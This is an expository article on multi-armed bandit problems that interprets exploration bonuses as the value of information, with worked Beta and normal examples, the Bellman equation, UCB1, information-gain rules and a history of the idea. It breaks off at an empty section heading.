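# Exploration Bonuses as the Value of Information in Bandit Problems

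## Bandits, belief states and exploration bonuses

In a multi-armed bandit problem, someone chooses repeatedly among options whose payoffs they do not fully know. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old nickname for the slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines, each with its own unknown rate of payment, and has to decide which lever to pull next, so the options are called arms. Kaufmann (2016), in *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation*, gives clinical trials as the original motivation for studying such problems and online advertising as a more recent one. In both cases, learning about an option requires trying it on a real patient or visitor, which leaves one fewer for the alternatives.

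In the standard version there are $K$ arms, and pulling arm $a$ yields a random reward from a distribution with mean $\mu_a$. Repeated pulls of an arm are independent draws from the same distribution, and the chooser sees only the reward of the arm just pulled. The aim is a large total reward, which is commonly defined in one of two ways. The first adds up the rewards over a fixed number of pulls $T$, called the horizon. The second lets the pulls continue forever but discounts later rewards, so that a reward one period later counts for only $\gamma$ times as much, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the weights on all future rewards sum to 100, roughly as if 100 undiscounted pulls remained. Both $T$ and $\gamma$ matter for exploration because they determine how long the chooser can benefit from what it learns.

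Always pulling the arm with the best average reward so far can leave the chooser permanently on a worse arm. Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and arm B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 (otherwise they give 0), and the chooser begins by trying each once. With probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, A gives 0 and B gives 1. A's average is then 0, while B's average will always stay above 0 because it includes a success. The chooser therefore pulls B forever and receives 0.2 less per pull, on average, than A would give. More data about B cannot correct the underestimate of A.

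### Beliefs and how a pull changes them

Avoiding that trap requires tracking how uncertain each average is. A Bayesian method does this with a probability distribution over each arm's unknown mean, which it updates by Bayes' rule after every reward. The distribution before any data is called the prior, and the updated distribution is called the posterior.

The Beta distribution is the convenient choice for describing beliefs about the success rate of an arm that pays 1 or 0. It has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and mean $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. Beta(1,1) is the uniform distribution, under which every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. A success adds one to $\alpha$ and a failure adds one to $\beta$. After a success, Beta(1,1) becomes Beta(2,1) and the expected success rate rises from 1/2 to 2/3; after a failure, it becomes Beta(1,2) and the expected rate falls to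 1/3. A chooser who started from the uniform prior and now holds Beta($\alpha$,$\beta$) has therefore seen $\alpha - 1$ successes and $\beta - 1$ failures (*Approximation Algorithms for Bayesian Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, 2013).

Before that first pull the chooser gives success a probability of 1/2, so the average of the two possible new means is ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 1/3 = 1/2, the same as the old mean. Under Bayesian updating, the expected change in an arm's estimated mean is always zero, even when a single pull could change the estimate a lot. So if a rule adds a bonus to an arm for being uncertain, the bonus cannot be the expected rise in that arm's own estimated mean.

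The other standard case has normally distributed rewards with a known variance $\sigma^2$. If the belief about the arm's mean is itself normal, with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, then a reward $x$ leaves it normal, with new values

$$m' = m + \frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}\,(x-m), \qquad \frac{1}{s'^2} = \frac{1}{s^2} + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}.$$

The estimate moves part of the way towards the observed reward, and it moves further when the belief was vague ($s^2$ large) or the rewards are not very noisy ($\sigma^2$ small). With $m = 0$ and $s^2 = \sigma^2 = 1$, a reward of 2 takes the mean to 1 and the variance to 1/2. The new variance does not depend on $x$, so the chooser can work out in advance how certain a given number of pulls will make them. Before the pull, the new mean $m'$ is normally distributed with mean $m$ and variance $s^2 - s'^2$. For yes/no arms, the new variance depends on the result,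 and a surprising result can increase it. For example, one failure from an arm at Beta(10,1) raises the variance from about 0.007 to about 0.011.

### The belief state and the Bellman equation

The belief state is the set of posteriors for all the arms. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field, also calls it the information state. It makes the rest of the history redundant. The posterior determines the probability of every possible next reward, as *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) explains, and the next reward and current posterior together determine the next posterior. The bandit is therefore a Markov decision process, a model of sequential choice in which the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of everything that comes next. Unusually, the state here is a state of knowledge, since the slot machines themselves don't change from one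 pull to the next.

In *Value Directed Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits with Structured Priors*, Cserna, Petrik and colleagues (2017) describe the case where each reward is 0 or 1. The state is a list of pairs $(\alpha_i, \beta_i)$, one for each arm. Pulling arm $i$ gives a reward of 1 and adds one to $\alpha_i$ with probability $\alpha_i/(\alpha_i+\beta_i)$; otherwise it gives a reward of 0 and adds one to $\beta_i$.

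For any Markov decision process the best achievable total satisfies a Bellman equation. In words: the value of a belief state is the largest amount any arm can offer, when each arm's offer is its expected immediate reward plus the discounted value, on average, of the belief state that will follow the pull. In symbols, write $b$ for the present belief state, $\bar\mu_a(b)$ for the expected reward of arm $a$ under it, and $b'$ for the belief state after the pull. Then

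$$V(b) = \max_a \Big\{ \bar\mu_a(b) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(b') \mid b, a\big] \Big\}.$$

With a fixed horizon and no discounting, the value also depends on the number $n$ of pulls left. *Thompson Sampling with Information Relaxation Penalties* (Min, Maglaras and Moallemi, 2019) gives the equation for this case. In the notation used here, it is $V_n(b) = \max_a \{\bar\mu_a(b) + \mathbb{E}[V_{n-1}(b') \mid b, a]\}$ with $V_0 = 0$.

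The equation can be solved by hand in a small case. The chooser has two pulls left and two arms. The belief about one arm is Beta(1,1), and the other arm is known to give exactly 0.55 every time. If the chooser pulls the sure arm first, they learn nothing about the uncertain one, so the best total is 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10. Pulling the uncertain arm first gives only 0.50 on average. But its expected rate then rises to 2/3 after a success, in which case the chooser pulls it again, or falls to 1/3 after a failure, in which case they switch to the sure arm. The last pull is therefore worth ½ × 0.667 + ½ × 0.55 = 0.608, and the total is 1.108. It is better to start with the uncertain arm, because this reduces the expected reward of the first pull by 0.05 but raises that of the second by 0.058. The gain depends entirely on being able to switch, and a chooser who had to use one arm for both pulls would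 do better with the sure one.

Cserna and colleagues give an example in which both arms are uncertain, ten pulls remain and the belief state is ((2,3),(10,10)). Starting from uniform priors, this is the state after one success in three pulls of the newer arm and nine in eighteen of the older one. The expected success rates are 0.4 and 0.5, so ten pulls of the older arm bring 5 successes on average. But the belief about the newer arm is nearly twice as wide, with a standard deviation of 0.20 against 0.11. A crude plan is to pull the newer arm up to twice, switch permanently to the older arm at the first failure, and stay with the newer arm if both pulls succeed. This plan brings 5.014 successes on average. With nine pulls left it has no advantage over always pulling the older arm, while with a hundred left it brings 51.3 successes against 50. The beliefs are the same in all these cases, but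 more remaining pulls give the chooser longer to use a discovery.

Solving the equation in full soon becomes impractical as the number of arms and pulls grows. Two yes/no arms and ten pulls give 1,001 possible belief states, including the initial and final ones, while five arms and fifty pulls give about 75 billion. Min and colleagues describe the finite-horizon equations as intractable, analytically and numerically, except in some special cases.

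The classic problem offers a way round this because its arms are independent, meaning that a reward from one gives no information about another, and their reward distributions stay fixed. A pull therefore changes only the belief about the pulled arm. *Bayesian adaptive bandit-based designs using the Gittins index for multi-armed trials* (2017) states that the posterior density of an arm not sampled "remains frozen". Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, accordingly treat the problem as repeatedly choosing which of several independent random processes to advance by one step. Real problems often violate the independence assumption. If the arms are a 5% and a 10% discount offered to customers, sales at one price are evidence about sales at the other.

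### Index rules and their bonuses

When beliefs about the arms do not interact, an index rule can assess each arm separately. It gives each arm a score, the index, computed from that arm's own data and possibly the time, and pulls the arm with the highest score. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of arms. Although the Bellman equation compares whole belief states, the index rule based on the Gittins index is optimal when the arms are independent and rewards are discounted. Kaufmann notes that the discounting is essential, and that the optimal policy for the undiscounted total reward over a fixed horizon is not an index rule.

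An arm's exploration bonus is its score minus its expected immediate reward. Always pulling the best average is the index rule whose bonus is zero. The best-known rule with a positive bonus is UCB1, where the letters stand for "upper confidence bound". Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, introduced it for rewards between 0 and 1. After one pull of every arm, the rule always takes the arm with the largest

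$$\bar{x}_a + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_a}},$$

where $\bar{x}_a$ is the average reward from arm $a$ so far, $n_a$ is the number of times the chooser has pulled it, and $t$ is the number of pulls of all arms together. There is no prior here, and the sample average stands in for the expected reward. The square root is the bonus, and Auer and colleagues relate it to the size of a confidence interval around the average.

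The two arms from before have one success in three pulls and nine in eighteen, so $t = 21$. The bonuses are 1.42 and 0.58, the scores are 1.76 and 1.08, and UCB1 pulls the newer arm. These bonuses are odd in two ways if one thinks of a bonus as roughly the value of exploring. A bonus of 1.42 is larger than any reward the arm could give in one pull. The bonus also grows while the arm goes unpulled. If the next 189 pulls all go elsewhere, it rises from 1.42 to 1.89, although the chooser has learned nothing new about the arm.

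Part of the explanation is that UCB1 and the Bellman equation serve different aims. The usual yardstick for a bandit rule is regret, the reward lost by not pulling the best arm every time. If $\mu^*$ is the highest of the arm means and $A_t$ is the arm pulled at time $t$, the frequentist regret over $T$ pulls is

$$R_\mu(T) = \mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} (\mu^* - \mu_{A_t})\right].$$

The subscript is there because a rule's regret depends on the arm means $\mu = (\mu_1, \dots, \mu_K)$, which are fixed but unknown. The frequentist wants a guarantee that holds whatever the means are. Auer and colleagues prove one for UCB1, showing that its regret grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of pulls for any reward distributions on [0,1]. For two arms with means 0.9 and 0.6, their bound is about 247 over 10,000 pulls, while choosing at random would give an expected regret of 1,500.

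Bayesian regret is the average of $R_\mu(T)$ over a prior $\Pi$ on the arm means, $\int R_\mu(T)\, d\Pi(\mu)$. For a given prior and horizon, minimizing it is equivalent to maximizing expected total reward, so solving the undiscounted Bellman equation gives a policy that minimizes it. Such a policy can neglect an arm that is good only under means the prior makes very unlikely, because those means hardly affect the average, whereas a policy that must have low regret for every set of means can't neglect that arm.

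However, "tools and objectives can be separated", as Kaufmann says. One can analyse the Bayesian regret of a rule built from confidence intervals, or the frequentist regret of a rule built from posteriors. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, makes the same distinction. So deriving a bonus from a frequentist argument does not by itself rule out a Bayesian interpretation.

Cserna and colleagues propose such a reading for any index rule. They take the bonus to be the expected value of the belief state after pulling the arm, minus its expected value at the same later time if the arm has not been pulled. They then describe this difference as "how much we have learned about the arm", which may not be the same thing, since a chooser can learn a great deal about an arm and have no use for that knowledge. Every index adds its bonus to an expected reward, so the bonus must also be in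 units of reward. When a rule scores an arm at 0.4 plus 0.1, the 0.4 is an amount of expected reward, which leaves the question of what, if anything, the 0.1 measures.

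## The value of an observation and the amount of information in it

Decision theory has a measure of what an observation is worth, and it comes in units of reward, as an exploration bonus must. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, used it to work out how much a decision-maker should pay for a sample before choosing. Howard (1966), in *Information Value Theory*, asked the same about perfect information, supplied by an imagined clairvoyant. The value of information is the best expected reward with the observation minus the best expected reward without it:

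$$\mathrm{VOI}(Y) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a)\mid Y]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a)].$$

Here $Y$ is the observation and $u(a)$ is the uncertain reward from act $a$. In the first term, the maximum is inside the outer expectation because the chooser sees $Y$ before choosing.

In the earlier example with two pulls left, one observation of the Beta(1,1) arm raised the expected reward of the last pull from 0.55 to 0.608, so the observation was worth 0.058. If the sure arm's reward were 0.70, the observation would be worth nothing, because even a success raises the uncertain arm's expected reward only to 0.667. The observation would also be worth nothing if the sure arm's reward were 0.30, because the uncertain arm would have the higher expected reward even after a failure. The value peaks at 0.083 when the sure arm's reward is 0.50 and the chooser is indifferent between the arms beforehand.

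### Why a free observation cannot lower expected value

Good (1967) proved that this quantity is never negative. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) explains that Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Ayer asked why someone betting on a horse should use a probability calculated from a lot of evidence rather than one calculated from a little, if both are correct relative to their evidence. Good answered that someone who maximizes expected utility, and can look at more evidence for free, expects to do at least as well by looking before choosing.

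The proof relies on two facts about beliefs. The first is that they form a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value equals its present value. The previous section showed this for an arm's estimated mean. It also holds for the probability of any hypothesis, because the average of the posterior probabilities over the possible results, weighted by the probability of each result, equals the prior.

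The second is that the best achievable expected reward is a convex function of beliefs. For example, suppose one arm either pays 1 on every pull, with probability $p$, or pays 0 on every pull, and another arm is known to pay 0.6. The expected reward is $p$ for the first arm and 0.6 for the second. Choosing the better arm therefore gives an expected reward that stays at 0.6 until $p = 0.6$ and then rises with $p$. The best expected reward is convex for any number of acts, because the expected reward of each act is linear in the probabilities and the maximum of linear functions is convex.

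Jensen's inequality finishes the argument. For a convex function $W$, the average of $W$ over several points is at least $W$ at the average point. Writing $p'$ for the belief after the observation,

$$\mathbb{E}[W(p')] \;\ge\; W(\mathbb{E}[p']) = W(p).$$

In the picture, an observation that settles the question moves $p$ to 0, where the chooser gets 0.6, or to 1, where the chooser gets 1. Starting from $p = 0.3$, the chooser gets an average of 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.72, compared with 0.6 without the observation. The difference of 0.12 is the value of the information for one choice.

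Good's own proof reaches the same conclusion in fewer steps, using the fact that picking the best act separately for each result is at least as good as picking one act for all of them. Frank Ramsey and Janina Hosiasson had come close to this result earlier. Ramsey drew the convex curve in an unpublished note in the 1920s (Skyrms reproduces the drawing in *The Value of Knowledge*), and Hosiasson published a related argument about repeated bets in 1931.

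An observation has zero value when some act is among the best after every possible result. It can therefore change the chooser's beliefs a great deal and still be worthless. Torsell's condition, that the whole set of best acts be the same after every result, is slightly stronger than necessary.

As Skyrms states it, the theorem assumes that the chooser expects to update by Bayes' rule and then pick the best act, and that observing does not alter the thing observed. His example of the last assumption failing comes from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello has to keep a match dry and knows that it is dry because he has already lit it. The theorem also fails in some rival decision theories, and *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that it does not carry over to choosers with imprecise beliefs or desires. A standard Bayesian bandit meets the theorem's conditions except that the observation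 isn't free, since pulling one arm uses up a period in which the chooser could have pulled another.

### The null action and the exact bonus

To account for that, the argument must cover the whole sequence of choices, which requires little change. A complete plan for the bandit assigns an arm to every possible record of past pulls and rewards. For any set of true reward distributions, the plan has an expected total reward. Under uncertainty, its expected total is the average of these totals weighted by the chooser's beliefs, so it is linear in those beliefs. The optimal value $V(b)$ is the maximum of these linear functions over all plans, so it is convex. By Jensen's inequality, no pull can lower the expected value of the belief state: $\mathbb{E}[V(b') \mid b, a] \ge V(b)$ for every arm $a$.

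Now compare a pull with the null action, the imagined act of letting a period pass without pulling anything. The null action earns nothing and teaches nothing, so the chooser starts the next period in the same belief state $b$, and the prospect is worth $\gamma V(b)$ today. Pulling arm $a$ and then continuing optimally is worth $\bar\mu_a(b) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(b') \mid b, a]$. The difference between them is

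$$\bar\mu_a(b) + \gamma\Big(\mathbb{E}[V(b')\mid b,a] - V(b)\Big).$$

The value-of-information reading of exploration bonuses is based on this identity, which comes from subtracting $\gamma V(b)$ from every arm's value in the Bellman equation. The subtraction doesn't change which arm is best, so a chooser who scores arms this way acts optimally. The first term is the expected immediate reward. The second is therefore the exploration bonus, and it equals the discounted expected change in the value of the chooser's state of knowledge. The bonus is never negative, and it is zero if pulling the arm can't give the chooser any information. The highest score equals $(1-\gamma)V(b)$, which is the value of the whole problem expressed as a constant reward per period.

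With a fixed horizon and $n$ pulls left, the bonus becomes $\mathbb{E}[V_{n-1}(b') \mid b, a] - V_{n-1}(b)$, where both values are taken with $n-1$ pulls left. In the two-pull example, the uncertain arm scores 0.50 + 0.058 = 0.558 and the sure arm scores 0.55, which correctly ranks the uncertain arm first. Cserna and colleagues use the same hypothetical step in which no arm is pulled to prove that an index rule and a suitable value function choose the same arms.

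The identity is exact, but it doesn't make the problem easier. $V$ is the optimal value of the entire bandit, so computing this bonus requires solving the Bellman equation. Each arm's bonus also depends on the beliefs about all the arms, because $V$ does, so the score is not an index.

### An arm that one pull reveals completely

The arm from the picture above makes the calculation short. It pays 1 every time with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0 every time, so a single pull reveals which kind it is. The other arm pays 0.6 every time, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, treat this kind of choice as an investment. Trying the uncertain arm costs 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 in expected immediate reward. With probability 0.3 the chooser discovers an arm that is better by 0.4 on every later pull, so the information pays an expected dividend of 0.12 per pull, the same 0.12 as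 before. The discounted weights of all later pulls sum to 0.9/0.1 = 9, which makes the information worth

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.3 \times 0.4}{0.1} = 1.08.$$

That is well above the cost. Exploring raises the total value from 6, for pulling the known arm forever, to 6.78.

The exact bonus is smaller than 1.08. The expected value of the belief state after the pull is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 = 7.2, and the optimal value before it is 6.78, so the identity gives a bonus of 0.9 × (7.2 − 6.78) = 0.378. The figure of 1.08 is the gain from learning now rather than never. But a chooser who takes the null action can still try the arm next period, so the exact bonus counts only what is lost by waiting. The difference between the two figures, 0.702, is the discounted value of being able to explore later (0.9 × 0.78).

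Both numbers exceed the cost of 0.3, and in this example they lead to the same decision whatever the known arm's reward. They are equal when exploring is not worthwhile, because someone who would not explore later learns nothing by waiting. Here, though, the value of the information still differs by a factor of nearly three depending on the alternative. The uncertain arm's total score equals the optimal value per period, 0.678, only with the smaller number.

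The same arm also shows how strongly the exact bonus depends on the other arms. Only the known arm's pay changes from row to row:

| Known arm pays | Immediate cost of trying the uncertain arm | Exact bonus of the uncertain arm | Better first pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.126 | uncertain |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.378 | uncertain |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.504 | uncertain |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.270 | known |
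| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0 | known |

When the known arm's reward is low, waiting to try the uncertain arm loses little, because the chooser would pull it next anyway. When the known arm's reward is nearly 1, a discovery can improve on it very little. The bonus is largest, at 0.51, when the known arm's reward is about 0.81, the uncertain arm's Gittins index. At that point, the bonus equals the immediate expected reward given up by pulling the uncertain arm.

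### The amount of information

In every row of that table, the chooser learns the same thing about the arm from the pull. Information gain measures how much the chooser learns as the expected reduction in entropy, where the entropy of a set of probabilities $p_i$ is $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$. The unit is the nat with natural logarithms and the bit with base-2 logarithms. The uncertain arm has probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, so its entropy is 0.88 bits. One pull removes all of it, whether the information is worth 0.504 or nothing.

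For a normally distributed belief with variance $s^2$, the entropy is $\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e\, s^2)$. One reward with noise variance $\sigma^2$ reduces the variance to $s'^2$, by the earlier updating rule for normal beliefs. The information gain is half the logarithm of the ratio of the two variances:

$$\mathrm{IG} = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{s^2}{s'^2} = \tfrac12\ln\Big(1+\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}\Big).$$

*Bandit Learning in General Open Multi-agent Systems* (2026) gives a formula of the same form for a more general model and uses it to bound the number of exploratory pulls. If every such pull must yield at least $\eta$ nats of information, their number cannot exceed the total gained divided by $\eta$.

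When the noise is large compared with the remaining uncertainty, the formula is close to $s^2/(2\sigma^2)$, so information gain is roughly proportional to the variance of the belief, and its square root to the standard deviation. Starting from a very vague belief, 25 pulls leave a standard deviation of $0.2\sigma$ and 100 pulls leave $0.1\sigma$. The standard deviation halves, while the information in the next pull falls to about a quarter, from 0.0196 to 0.0050 nats. A bonus proportional to the standard deviation, as in many confidence bounds, is therefore roughly proportional to the square root of information gain.

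The square root matters in practice. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, study agents that add expected information to expected reward, as in active inference, a theory of behaviour from neuroscience. The core theory does not specify how much reward a nat of information is worth. In the Markov decision processes they analyse, the error in an estimated value shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$ after $N$ visits, while information gain shrinks like $1/N$. A bonus proportional to information gain therefore becomes too small to make up for an unlucky early estimate. On some problems, an agent that always takes the top-scoring action then has a constant probability of permanently abandoning the best one, and its regret grows in proportion to time. Taking the square root of the information gain, and multiplying it by the range of possible values and a logarithmic factor,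 prevents this.

Even so, Kandemir and Çelikok's guarantee for the corrected bonus is weaker than the one for a rival method whose bonus directly measures uncertainty about value. The corrected bonus has the stronger guarantee when an adversary picks each new reward function after seeing the agent's data. Information gain about how the world behaves does not depend on the reward function, so it prepares the agent for goals it has not yet received. This preparation does not help in an ordinary bandit, where the goal never changes.

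### Much information and almost no value

Suppose the belief about an arm's mean is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0,1), its rewards have noise variance 1, and a second arm is known to give a reward of 10. One pull of the first arm provides ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.35 nats (half a bit) of information about its mean, much more than the later pulls in the previous example. But the new estimate of the mean is only half the observed reward, so the reward would have to exceed 20 to change the chooser's decision.

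*Delightful Exploration* (2026) uses Jensen's inequality to show that, for arms with independent posteriors, one noisy observation is worth no more to the next choice than learning the arm's true mean $\mu$ exactly. Learning $\mu$ helps only if it is above 10, so the gain per pull is at most $\mathbb{E}[\max(\mu - 10, 0)]$, which is about 7.5 × 10⁻²⁵. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the weights of all later pulls sum to 99, so the exact bonus is below 10⁻²², while pulling the arm reduces the immediate expected reward by 10. As $\sigma^2$ falls towards zero, the information gain grows without limit, but the value stays below the same upper limit.

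Even information about which choice is best does not track value. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) shows this with an example in which the chooser must guess two independent bits and may look at only one of them first. The first bit is 1 with probability ½ and the second with probability $q < ½$. The loss from a wrong guess about the first is $\varepsilon$ times the loss from a wrong guess about the second. Looking at the first bit yields a full bit of information about the optimal decision, and looking at the second yields less. But the first look has $\varepsilon/(2q)$ times the value of the second, which is less than 1 when $\varepsilon < 2q$. With $q = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.002$, the first look yields 1 bit and the second 0.47 bits, yet the first has one hundredth of the value. Making $\varepsilon$ smaller brings this ratio arbitrarily close to zero.

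### Rules that pursue information itself

Somewhat surprisingly, some rules that maximize only information perform very well. *Infomax strategies for an optimal balance between exploration and exploitation* (Reddy, Vergassola and Celani, 2016) tests two of them on arms that pay 1 or 0. The Info-id rule pulls the arm with the largest expected information gain about which arm is best. Info-p instead maximizes information about the best arm's success rate, which the chooser does not need to know in order to choose. Yet Info-p earns the optimal payoff in the long run, while Info-id identifies the best arm as fast as possible but earns less.

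The reason is that Info-p has to pull the best arm to learn how good it is. After $n_1$ pulls of the leading arm, one more reduces the entropy of the highest success rate by about $1/(2n_1)$. The trailing arm matters only because it might be the better one. The probability of that falls roughly as $e^{-n_2 D}$ after $n_2$ pulls, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily the two arms can be told apart from data. The rule switches between the arms to balance these two effects. After $n$ total pulls, it has pulled the trailing arm about $(\ln n)/D$ times. Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that this is the smallest number possible in the long run for any rule that does well on every bandit. With success rates of 0.9 and 0.8, the leading term is about 470 pulls of the worse arm in a billion.

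Calculating these entropies is slow. In *Approximate information maximization for bandit games*, Barbier–Chebbah, Vestergaard and colleagues (2023) replace them with a closed formula that treats the bulk of the distribution and its upper tail separately. They prove that the resulting rule is asymptotically optimal for two arms with normally distributed rewards. They also note that trying to identify the best arm leads to too much exploration, which makes regret grow linearly.

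Despite this success, information and value coincide only for a well-chosen target and in the right sort of problem. Information about the highest mean handles the N(0,1) arm sensibly, since pulling that arm reveals almost nothing about a maximum that is almost certainly 10. But the Info-p calculation includes neither a discount factor nor a horizon, so the rule explores just as much with one pull left as with a billion, although the last pull should always go to the arm with the highest expected reward.

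The one-pull arm shows another difference between the amount of information and its value. When the known arm's reward is 0.9, the highest mean is either 0.9 or 1, and only pulling the uncertain arm can reveal which. A pure information-maximizer therefore pulls it, giving up 0.6 in expected immediate reward for a bonus of 0.27. Afterwards no pull yields any information, so the rule gives no reason to prefer the better arm. Info-p exploits in ordinary bandits because the rewards are noisy, so there is always more to learn about the best arm. Information-directed sampling does take reward into account, and *Information-directed sampling for bandits* (2025) describes it as balancing immediate regret against information gain.

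### Stratonovich's "value of information"

The physicist Ruslan Stratonovich gave the name "value of information" to something else again, and Sledge and Príncipe (2018), in *An Analysis of the Value of Information*, bring that version to bandits. They start from a default policy, a set of probabilities $p_0(a)$ for pulling each arm, and look for the policy $p$ with the highest expected reward among those that stay close to it:

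$$\max_p \sum_a p(a)\,\bar\mu_a \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)} \le \varphi.$$

The sum on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, and here it measures how far the new policy departs from the default. Sledge and Príncipe call this policy information. Suppose two arms have expected rewards of 0.6 and 0.3, and the default is to choose between them by tossing a fair coin. With $\varphi = 0$, the chooser gets 0.45 on average. With $\varphi = 0.53$ bits, they can pull the better arm nine times in ten and get 0.57, and with a full bit they can pull it every time and get 0.6.

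Stratonovich's criterion gives the best reward attainable for a given amount of policy information. It does not account for what the chooser may learn from the next pull, so it does not measure the value of an observation as Raiffa and Schlaifer define it, which is the gain from seeing a particular result before choosing. Its solution is a softmax rule, which pulls arms at random with probabilities that rise exponentially with their estimated rewards, without adding a bonus to each arm.

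The rule explores through that randomness and through some uniformly random pulls that Sledge and Príncipe add. They prove that regret is logarithmic when the rule shifts from random pulls towards the apparent best arm on a suitable schedule. Setting that schedule requires a number smaller than the gap between the best arm's mean and the next best, and the chooser normally does not know that gap. A second version does not require this number, but its regret grows as a slightly higher power of the logarithm.

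## How the interpretation developed

The Bellman equation for bandits dates from the 1950s, and the exact bonus follows from it by a single subtraction. But most descriptions of a bonus as the value of learning date from the 1990s. In between, control engineers, economists, statisticians and computer scientists found different reasons to score an uncertain option above its expected reward.

### What is known becomes part of the state

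The biostatistician William Thompson posed the bandit problem in 1933. The statistician Peter Whittle recalled that it so exhausted Allied analysts during the Second World War that someone suggested dropping it over Germany as intellectual sabotage. Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, retells the story and traces the Bayesian solution to 1956, when Richard Bellman studied the choice between one arm with a known success rate and one with an unknown rate. Bellman assumed an infinite horizon with discounting and proposed solving the problem by dynamic programming.

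Also in 1956, Bradt, Johnson and Karlin introduced the name "two-armed bandit", first for a chooser who knows the two success rates but not which arm has which, and then for unknown rates. The version with known rates needs no exploration bonus. A result from either arm is evidence about both, and Feldman proved in 1962 that a chooser who starts with no reason to favour either arm should always pull the one that currently looks better. Optimal choices were much harder to compute when the rates were unknown. In 1964 Steck computed them on a Univac computer with a discount factor of 0.95, but only for 25 pulls.

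Bellman and Kalaba (1959), in *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes*, stated the general idea. The state of their process has a physical part, such as the position of a machine, and an "information pattern", the decision-maker's current probability distribution over what each action will do. An action changes both parts, and the best achievable value of the pair satisfies a Bellman equation. A bandit's belief state is the special case with no physical part. In their formulation, the reward depends only on where the process ends, so there is no immediate reward to separate from a bonus. The information gained from an action contributes through the value of the next state.

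Their worked example is a quantity $u$ that someone tries to hold near zero:

$$u_{k+1} = a\,u_k + r_k + v_k.$$

Here $v_k$ is the control, $a$ is a known constant, and $r_k$ is a disturbance that equals 1 with an unknown probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. After $m$ ones and $n$ zeros, the belief about $p$ is the prior multiplied by $p^m(1-p)^n$ and rescaled. The state is therefore just three numbers, $u$, $m$ and $n$, and a computer can handle the equation. But the decision-maker can work out $r$ afterwards from $a$, $u$ and $v$ whatever the control was, so every action is equally informative and there is never a choice between steering and learning.

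The choice of control affects how much can be learned if the unknown quantity multiplies the control. Suppose that the system's state follows $u_{k+1} = u_k + \theta v_k$ plus normal noise with variance 1, where $v_k$ is the control and $\theta$ is unknown. A control of zero then gives no information about $\theta$. If the belief about $\theta$ is normal, each step adds $v_k^2$ to the reciprocal of its variance, so one control of size 2 is as informative as four of size 1. However, the larger control may push the system far from its target. Around 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum named this problem dual control, because the same action both steers the system and provides information about it.

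Control theorists also used the economic term early. Bar-Shalom and Tse published *Caution, Probing and the Value of Information in the Control of Uncertain Systems* in 1976. Their method approximates future costs by quadratic functions around a planned path and separates out the part that probing can reduce. This probing term comes from an approximate value function, much as the exact bonus comes from the true one. Twenty years later, Duff and Barto wrote in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems* that, at least on certain problems, the approach outperforms controllers that treat their estimates as exact, but that it is computationally unwieldy.

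### An index above the mean, and a confidence width

Gittins and Jones published the optimal index rule for discounted rewards in 1974, and Gittins developed the theory in 1979. Duff and Barto express an arm's index as the highest ratio of expected discounted reward to expected discounted time that one can get by pulling the arm and choosing when to stop. Stopping after one pull gives a ratio equal to the arm's expected reward, so the index cannot be lower than that.

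An arm's index is often higher than its expected reward. The earlier arm, which one pull reveals completely, has an expected reward of 0.3 and an index of 0.81. Someone who stops after a 0 but continues forever after a 1 expects 3 units of reward over 3.7 units of discounted time, and the index is the ratio of the two. The excess of 0.51 comes from choosing the best stopping time, not from a bonus added to encourage exploration. Gittins and Wang named this excess the learning component in 1992.

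In economics, Rothschild's "A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing" (1974) treated a shop that does not know the demand for its product as the gambler and its possible prices as the arms. Charging an unfamiliar price is then an investment in knowledge, although a shop that invests optimally may still permanently settle on the less profitable price.

Such a shop has failed by the standard of the work that Lai and Robbins began in 1985. Jacko separates the schools of bandit research by how they weigh learning against earning. Gittins and his followers use the discount factor to set the balance, while Donald Berry and his followers use the horizon. Robbins's school puts finding the better arm in the long run ahead of earnings along the way. It also uses no prior, so it has no belief state whose value a pull could change.

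Lai and Robbins scored each arm by the upper end of a confidence interval. They let the interval widen slowly as the total number of pulls grew, so that an unlucky start could not exclude the best arm forever. UCB1 is a later, simpler version of their rule. The bonus added to an arm's average is the same however patient the chooser is, so it is hard to interpret as the value of using the information later.

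### The term "exploration bonus" in reinforcement learning

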